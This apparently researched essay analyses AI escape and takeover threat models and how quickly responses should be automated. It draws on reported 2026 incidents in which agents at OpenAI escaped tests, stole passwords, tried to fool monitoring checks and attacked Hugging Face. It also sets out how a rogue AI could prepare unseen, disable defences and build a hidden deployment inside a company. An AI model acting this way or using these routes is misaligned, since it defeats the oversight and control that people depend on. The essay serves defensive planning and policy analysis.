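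Yudkowsky doubts that economic changes would give people much warning of a more capable AI. Legal limits can delay the use of a capable system, as when a self-driving car needs permission to use the road, and an AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to hide how capable it has become.

So far, events fit Christiano's picture better. In 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's tests clumsily and where its monitoring software could detect them, long before any AI could have taken over a company. But early warnings are useful only if people act on them, and OpenAI let 46 days pass between the first warning and the theft from Hugging Face.

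### How much time faster thinking saves

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. The same reasoning applies to an AI that thinks faster but still has to wait for other things. If a stage takes time *T*, a share *w* of it is waiting, and the AI does everything else *s* times faster, then:

new time = *T* × (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

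For a stage that takes ten days, this gives:

| Share spent waiting | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.05 days | 5 days |
| A tenth | 26 hours | 24 hours |
| A hundredth | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| None | 2.4 hours | under a second |

Beyond a certain speed, an AI that thinks faster saves almost no time unless it can also avoid waiting. If a stage still takes 26 hours, a prepared company has enough time to stop agents on its own machines, but an unprepared one probably doesn't.

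The formula keeps the list of steps fixed. This is an important weakness, because a cleverer AI could choose a plan with less waiting.

| What the AI waits for | How it might avoid the wait | What it would probably still face |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | Find a password that needs no approval, or impersonate someone who can give it | Approvals that need a physical key |
| Its own failed attempts | Choose better, or try many routes at once | More traces from parallel attempts |
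| Copying its weights | Compress them, or stay on machines that already hold them | The capacity of the cable |
| Income to rent computers | Steal money or break into computers | Owners who notice |
| Experiments and deliveries | Plan fewer experiments and order from several suppliers at once | The time cells take to grow and lorries take to arrive |

In July, the agents at OpenAI spent most of two days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Better-informed agents could have saved nearly all of that time without thinking any faster. So how long a stage takes now is a poor guide to how short it could be, even after an analyst subtracts the time spent thinking.

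The most reliable delays are the ones an AI can't plan around. Physics imposes some, such as a drone's flight time. People can create others, as Railway did when it made its 48-hour delay on deletions also apply to commands from programs. An AI a million times faster would still have to wait 48 hours, as long as it couldn't change the setting.

Defenders can also use faster AI, but the same formula limits how much they gain. Hugging Face said its AI analysis let it "match the adversary's speed", but that refers to reading the logs, which is only part of a response. Suppose a company needs four hours to understand an alert and one hour to decide and act. If AI makes the understanding ten times faster, the response shrinks from five hours to 84 minutes, and 60 of those minutes are spent deciding and acting. Authorizing an engineer in advance to act would then save more time than a better model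 would.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI that improved itself during an attack could spend less time thinking and find better plans as it went. In late 2026 the evidence on how fast AI improves AI was mixed, even within a single company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI had automated parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated it end to end. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. A chief executive has reasons to make progress sound impressive, but it is also possible that AI had sped up many tasks without yet changing the overall pace, or that the pace had changed since the report.

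METR found a clearer effect at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

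If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

- A model's abilities depend on better methods and on the computing power used to train it. Computing power did not grow faster, so methods must have improved about two to three times as fast as before.
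- Finding better methods takes research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas first. Keeping up the faster pace for months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. On these figures, making the researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because so much of the work involves waiting for experiments.

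The square root allows a larger speed-up than Amdahl's law because it sets no ceiling. If half of all research time were unavoidable waiting, then under Amdahl's law no amount of labour could more than double the pace. Under the square root, a hundredfold increase in labour would improve methods ten times as fast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the Anthropic result counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, in which extra labour barely helps. But the result doesn't test his own more moderate view, in which limited computing power stops the speed-up at several times today's pace. He calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable".

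Others expect bottlenecks to slow AI progress less. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* considers limited computing power, the continuing need for people and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and concludes that none of these would definitively slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But METR looked only about a year ahead, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

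The 80% figure is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and might be the same one-off gain. A one-off gain would not compound, so any extrapolation depends heavily on whether Anthropic's doubling was one.

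### The sudden fall in OpenAI's training loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released in November, reports a different kind of evidence, the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on some of the company's own code. A new model first learns to predict text, a step called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of these data, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

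AI doing AI research could have caused this, but so could ordinary catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power that had become available in the meantime. The new trend starts at about the time of the model that OpenAI's president described as the result of two years' research. gw is right that METR should have discussed this explanation, which seems at least as likely as self-improvement.

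The measurement also has problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of test code is small. The curve also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants, as Kaplan also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Two broader measures of ability show no matching break in their trends. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output.

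AI progress has probably sped up, and AI has probably contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. All of these changes took months. Even superintelligence within a year, the naive extrapolation in Cotra's subtitle, would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. According to outside estimates cited by gw, a company's largest training runs take three to four months, and an AI hiding on scattered hacked machines would struggle to match that. An AI inside a developer's data centre might not have to, because the company would be training the next model anyway.

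The more immediate danger is that today's attack times go out of date. OpenAI's best public model in July never got through AISI's Zero Energy network. By November, its successor could typically do it in about 15 hours. Defences designed around the July model could be too slow before a company has finished installing them. OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but warns against relying on loss alone. Such limits would give defenders time to catch up if companies kept to them.

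### Preparing unseen and striking at once

An AI might also wait to attack until it could kill everyone at once, leaving people no time to respond. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that designs proteins, emails the designs to companies that make them to order, and persuades or pays someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world, enter people's bodies and, on a timer, kill everyone within the same second.

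Nobody has built such machines, and many scientists doubt that anyone could. Yudkowsky does not think the argument depends on this method, because an AI much cleverer than he is would find a better one. The argument is that a capable AI would not start a fight that people could see coming. If nobody detected the preparation, people would learn of the threat only when the harm occurred, leaving them no time to prevent it.

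A faster reaction would not help much against such an attack. In Yudkowsky's version it wouldn't help at all, because the machines are already inside their victims. In a less extreme case, an AI might spend a year collecting power companies' passwords and then open all their circuit breakers at the same time. An automatic defence might cut the AI off within a second, but it couldn't close the breakers again, and restoring the power would take hours or days.

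The AI might also have disabled the defence during that year, perhaps with stolen passwords like the ones OpenAI's agents obtained for its monitoring tool. Another weakness is that people increasingly rely on AI to learn what other AI systems are doing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the transcripts, but said they were "not confident" they would have detected any, according to Platformer. An AI that took control of a defence that can isolate thousands of machines within seconds could also use it as a weapon.

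Earlier detection helps more here than a faster reaction. Suppose an AI has to prepare for 200 days, and defenders have a 1% chance of finding it each day. It has about a 13% chance of staying hidden throughout. If the daily chance of detection rises to 2%, its chance of staying hidden falls below 2%. Cutting the defenders' reaction time from an hour to a second changes neither figure.

This sum overstates the defenders' chances because it counts each day as an independent chance to catch the AI. A capable AI could learn what the monitors look for and avoid it, so two hundred days of the same checks would be little better than one. Defenders would need different kinds of checks, preferably including some the AI doesn't know about. But an AI that wants to strike everywhere has to prepare for each target, and each additional target gives more people a chance to notice.

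### What automatic defences could still do

A surprise attack may still take time to do its damage, and an automatic defence can stop it partway. In December 2025, security software stopped an attack partway at the larger of the two Polish heating plants, nine months after the first suspicious activity there. It could do so because the intruders had not disabled it or learned to avoid its decoy files.

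In a report on a cyber wargame, Breaking Defense (2026) says US Army officials want AI agents that can stop a breach themselves as well as warn people about it. One official, Eubank, said that telling defenders to "patch faster" was "just unrealistic" against AI agents. The wargame produced no definitive answers about how much autonomy such a defence should have.

Automatic defences are therefore worth having against a hidden attacker, but they don't replace the search for one. They help most against harm that spreads from machine to machine, because stopping it early protects everything it has not reached, and least against harm that happens everywhere at once. They also have to survive the attacker's preparations, which is easier for a simple device with separate controls than for an AI that runs on the same network as the attacker.

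### Cotra's forecast

In late August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that agents would probably be able to establish a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. In passages quoted by Platformer, she says the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Some readers took her to mean that a takeover could come within six months, but her forecast covers only the first step of a much longer path:

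1. Agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the systems that should detect and remove it.
3. The company keeps supplying computing power and training better models.
4. The agents draw the new models into the group, and these hide and expand it further.
5. The company hands more and more of its work to the compromised systems, until they effectively control it and its future models.
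6. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, which could then seize power by force.

Cotra gives no length for the whole path. It would probably take many months at least, since new generations of models have to be trained and governments have to come to rely on them. People also have to keep paying for chips, starting training runs and handing over work. Any of them could stop, and none would have to decide within seconds. But if the deployment stays hidden, they would see no reason to stop, and the later decisions would look routine.

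The forecast is one expert's judgement. She bases it largely on how much worse the July attack was than the cheating by single agents known six months earlier, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend. The July agents also made little effort to hide from people, so the attack showed little about how well a group that tried to hide could do so. But METR had already found in early 2026 that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, so the forecast is mostly about keeping one hidden. The forecast seems plausible enough to justify companies searching for such deployments now, while agents are still bad at hiding.

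### The players who unplugged the servers and lost

In a scenario exercise in Washington, AI experts and current and former officials faced an AI that went rogue openly, which gave them as clear a warning as they could hope for. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a fictional account of AI companies automating their own research. The players unplugged the servers internationally, but according to one of them, they still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. At the end, most players agreed that it would probably find a way to regain power.

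The players had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them against the hidden copy. A general shutdown can leave such a copy as the most capable system still running. Keeping trusted systems on would avoid that, but somebody would first have to establish which ones could be trusted.

The decisive delay in this exercise lasted months. In tests, a small model has copied itself to another server in under an hour, so an automatic shutdown in the first minutes might have saved the players. A response within a day might also have worked if the AI had needed more than a day to get its weights out. The players' failure supports deciding in advance who can order a shutdown abroad, but only partly supports letting a machine order it.

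None of this is evidence of how long a real escape would take. The scenario assumed an AI clever enough to hide, and the players judged its final victory by discussion. Fiction gives no better estimate, because authors choose how much computing power and how many robots the AI can use. In Gwern Branwen's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the AI destroys humanity within about a month. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025), the AI must first help design a biological weapon and recruit human allies, and it wins about a year and a half after its training. Exercises and stories are more useful for finding steps missing from a plan, such as searching for escaped copies before declaring a shutdown complete.

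## Which responses should be automatic?

A company can pause a single agent and restart it a few minutes later with almost no loss. A government that cuts off a country's internet also disrupts its hospitals, banks and food deliveries, and some of that harm is permanent. It makes sense to let a machine order the pause by itself, but not the internet shutdown. Most responses lie between these two, and a short calculation helps decide which of them to automate.

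### A rule for leaving the decision to a machine

When an alarm goes off, a machine can respond at once or wait until a person has looked. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the alarm is real.
- *q* is the chance that waiting for a person would be too late, if the alarm is real.
- *H* is the harm that an immediate response would avoid.
- *C* is the cost of a needless response.

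A machine does better than a person only if the alarm is real and the person would be too late. It does worse if the alarm is false, because a person would have seen that nothing was wrong. The response should therefore be automatic when:

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here are two examples with invented numbers.

| | Pausing one AI run | Cutting off a country's internet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the alarm is real (*p*) | 1% | 10% |
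| Chance that waiting is too late (*q*) | 50% | 5% |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Cost of a needless response (*C*) | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected gain from not waiting | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Expected cost of not waiting | $990 | $9 billion |

The automatic pause is worth about 50 times what it costs, and it would still be worthwhile with nearly 5,000 false alarms for every real one.

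For the internet shutdown, the expected cost of not waiting is 18 times the gain. The chance that waiting is too late is small because a shutdown takes hours to organise, so half an hour of discussion adds little to the delay. Officials can use that half hour to learn more about the threat. If they couldn't learn more, a 10% chance of a real threat would just about justify the shutdown, since 10% of $100 billion is slightly more than 90% of $10 billion.

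The rule assumes that the person judges correctly. But people can dismiss a real alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026, so *q* should include that chance.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the rule is still useful when a tenfold error wouldn't change the answer, as in both examples. When such an error would reverse the answer, a company can't rely on the calculation, but it can look for a less disruptive response, such as a pause that ends unless a person extends it.

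An attacker can also trigger false alarms on purpose. At $1,000 each, 10,000 needless pauses a month would cost $10 million, as much as the attack they are meant to prevent. Worse, annoyed staff might turn the automatic pause off, much as the captain of the *Stark* kept his gun in manual mode. A company could limit the number of automatic pauses per day, but an attacker could use up the limit before the real attack. It is better to make each pause cheaper by saving the agent's work so that it can resume where it stopped.

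### OpenAI's rules after July

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described a new procedure for alerts about its own agents. Monitoring software reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and the response then has up to four steps:

1. When the software flags something worrying, OpenAI's goal is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour of the day or night. Those staff may end the experiment immediately.
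3. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers the page within "a short period of time", a system that OpenAI is still building would end the test automatically.

If everyone meets these targets, the pause comes at most an hour after the flag. That would have been soon enough on 19 July, when agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, but far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds or a transfer of weights that takes 80 seconds.

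The first 30 minutes are a goal, and OpenAI hasn't said how short the "short period" is. Its published plan also applies the automatic ending only to tests, not to training runs or the agents its staff use for everyday programming.

If an action takes seconds, the check has to come before it. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any command that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. The agents in the July attack were working without this review. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the attack.

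### What happens if nobody answers

The fourth step of OpenAI's procedure is a default stop, which means that the activity ends unless a person decides that it should continue.

A default stop halts an agent unless a person lets it continue. Usually, people have only a veto, so the agent carries on until somebody stops it, even if the engineer is asleep or the message never arrives. An attacker can then gain time by disabling the paging system, but with a default stop, the same sabotage would end the attacker's own run.

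A default stop and a fully automatic weapon can both act without a person's approval. But a weapon such as Phalanx fires within seconds, and nobody can call the rounds back. A default stop gives people a chance to decide first. If they don't decide in time, it only switches something off, and they can switch it back on the next morning.

However, suddenly stopping an agent that schedules ambulances or balances an electricity grid could cause deaths. For such work, the default should be to hand over to a simpler backup system or to human staff, and somebody has to test the handover before an emergency.

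### Five seconds in the futures market

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses for years, and one helped end the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., an American fund manager's computer program began selling a large number of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Within minutes, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28 the exchange's own software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, buying interest had grown, and prices began to recover. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through (IFM 2011). Buyers therefore had time to return before the next sale pushed the price down again.

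The exchange didn't need to know who had caused the fall. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

The pause covered only one market. Trading in many individual shares continued, some of it at absurd prices, and the exchanges later cancelled trades at prices that differed by 60% or more from those just before the fall. The market-wide trading halt did not trigger because the overall fall was too small. An AI company could make a similar mistake by pausing one run while other agents keep using passwords they got from it.

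FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. American exchanges now also have longer halts, which *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes.

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| One share reaches the edge of its permitted price range and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
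| The S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13% | All trading stops for 15 minutes, if this happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | All trading stops until the next day |

The exchanges stopped all trading in this way on 9 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic (JD Supra). Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, said such pauses give investors "time to absorb information", according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. The automatic step only pauses trading, and people use the pause to decide what to do next.

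A pause for AI agents should last until a person has examined what they did. Trading restarts automatically after a pause because most traders want an orderly market and will have calmed down, but a hostile agent will resume its attack as soon as it can.

### From pausing a run to counterattacking

The table below applies the rule to seven responses, from mildest to most drastic. The last column is a judgement, and a company with unusual risks might reasonably choose differently.

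| Response | How reversible it is | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | Almost completely, if the company saves the agent's work | A machine, at once. A person approves the restart |
| Revoke credentials (passwords and keys) | Staff can issue new ones in minutes or hours, but programs that used the old ones fail meanwhile | A machine for the agent's own credentials, the engineer on call for shared ones |
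| Isolate a cluster (a group of connected machines) | Staff can reconnect it within hours, though some work may be lost | A machine if two independent alarms agree, otherwise the engineer on call |
| Lock weights | Fully, if the keys are safe, but any service using the model stops | A machine can block an unusual transfer. A senior security officer decides whether to lock a model that customers use |
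| Shut down a data centre | Restarting may take hours or days, and customers may suffer lasting harm | A company executive on duty, or a government with legal authority |
| Cut networks | People can reconnect the cables, but cannot undo deaths and losses during the outage | The company for its own connections, the head of government for a country's |
| Counterattack | Usually not at all | Political leaders, after establishing who is responsible |

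A needless response does more harm the further down the table it is. Waiting also tends to matter less, because the bigger measures take longer to carry out. The main exception is copying weights, which can take under two minutes, so companies should limit outgoing traffic permanently rather than wait for an alarm.

The milder responses also make the drastic ones less urgent. If a machine has already paused the suspicious run and cancelled its passwords, the executive deciding whether to shut down the data centre can take an hour. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and a series of steps like this is one way to do this.

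Gruetzemacher divides responses differently, according to the AI's intentions. For an accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly. For an AI deliberately working against people, he recommends a planned series of escalating measures, with authorised officials approving each step. He reasons that disconnecting the systems stops an accident, while an adversary adapts to each measure.

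That is a good argument for involving people in a long struggle with an adversary, but it is less helpful in the first few minutes, when nobody knows which kind of incident they are facing. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, but they also stole passwords and took over servers. Whatever the agents intended, an engineer watching them could at least have known that a pause was reversible.

### Nuclear explosions, internet shutdowns and hunter AI

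Some proposed countermeasures go well beyond shutting down a data centre. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that might reach a rogue AI anywhere in the world. He chose options the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice, and assumed the AI threatened humanity or the survival of the government.

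The first is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space, which would induce high voltages in electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Even then the computers might survive, because a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and many data centres are similar.

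The pulse might do more damage to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this is a viable option, and a machine should never be able to trigger it.

The second option is to shut down the internet, and he considers three ways to do it:

- **Stopping the routing of traffic.** The large companies that run the internet's backbone would all have to withdraw the routes they announce to other networks. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
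- **Disabling the system that turns names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve are American. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables, counting planned ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but cutting every connection is not feasible.

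All three would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. An automatic trigger might also save little time with the second method. If that method takes a day to work, an hour's deliberation adds only about 4% to the total delay.

The third option is specialised AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would be limited to stolen machines.

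Vermeer thinks these tools are the most likely of the three options to work, but they are highly speculative. A tool that hunts a rogue AI might need so much independence to beat it that people could lose control of the tool too. A built-in off switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

He concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so prevention and advance planning matter more. He calls the study preliminary, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people know which machines to target.

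### Automatic systems that react to one another

Only a machine is fast enough to stop some attacks, such as the Slammer worm and the data-wiping at the Polish heating plant. As AI agents get faster, more attacks will happen this quickly.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger, warns that automatic responses could also lead to a "flash war", in which rival countries' systems react to one another and escalate a conflict before people can intervene. He compares this to the flash crash, in which fast trading programs passed contracts back and forth among themselves. An exchange can halt trading for everybody, but two countries at war have no equivalent authority that can impose a pause.

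Suppose hackers take over a server at one country's power company and use it to attack a second country, whose automatic defence disables the server. The first country's defence detects an attack on its power system and disables the server that launched it. Both systems have responded as their designers intended, and they could exchange a dozen attacks before anyone in either government reads the first alert. An automatic counterattack would also leave no time to establish who was responsible, which was very important to the players in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe.

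The two arguments are mostly about different actions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The security software at the Polish plant blocked a program on the plant's own computers, which no foreign government could have taken for an attack. Scharre's scenario requires systems that attack somebody else's machines. A sensible limit is therefore to let an automatic response switch off only what its owner controls, and to require human approval for anything that affects other systems.

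Even purely protective measures can trigger one another, as disconnecting power stations did in Spain's 2025 blackout. If hundreds of companies' defences cut off every network that looked suspicious, they might bring down services that no attacker had touched. Companies that depend on one another should test their automatic defences together. Each company should also limit how much its defences can disconnect without a person's approval.

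### The AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. law specifically requires AI companies to be able to shut their models down, but a bill before Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

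The department could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that such an incident had occurred. It would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to keep the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could study them and the company could restart the model later.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

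The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer these models to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

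However, the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack, which its sponsors cite as a reason for the bill. A lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they reached the internet, but Congress could settle the matter by changing the wording.

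Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises another difficulty: a capable model may copy itself elsewhere, hide its motives or disable the switch. A company can make the switch harder to disable by putting it on separate equipment that no agent can reach, but a switch inside the company won't stop a copy running on somebody else's machines.

The bill would also do little about speed. The department could issue an order only after an incident, and might not learn of the incident for two weeks. The bill's main benefit would be that companies had to build working controls beforehand, which their own staff could use within minutes. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to a backup, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. That would come closer to a graduated response, but the department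 could decide not to require these measures.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats in January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which might help him if he had to reintroduce it.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office called this improvised use of the law awkward. A law written for shutdowns would at least make clear who can order one and how a company can challenge the order.

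### What human control requires

Moran described the bill's purpose as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Politicians who call for human control rarely specify when the human has to act, though the timing makes a large practical difference.

If human control meant that a person had to approve every stop, it would rule out the automatic pause, one of the simplest and most useful defences. It would also protect the AI's freedom to keep running more than people's ability to control it. An automatic pause is compatible with human control if people set the limits in advance, can stop the AI at any time and are the only ones who can restart it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes a similar view of human judgement.

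The requirement for human approval should be stricter for actions that harm others or are irreversible. A law could let machines stop an AI without approval but still require a named person to authorise a national internet shutdown or an attack on another country's computers.
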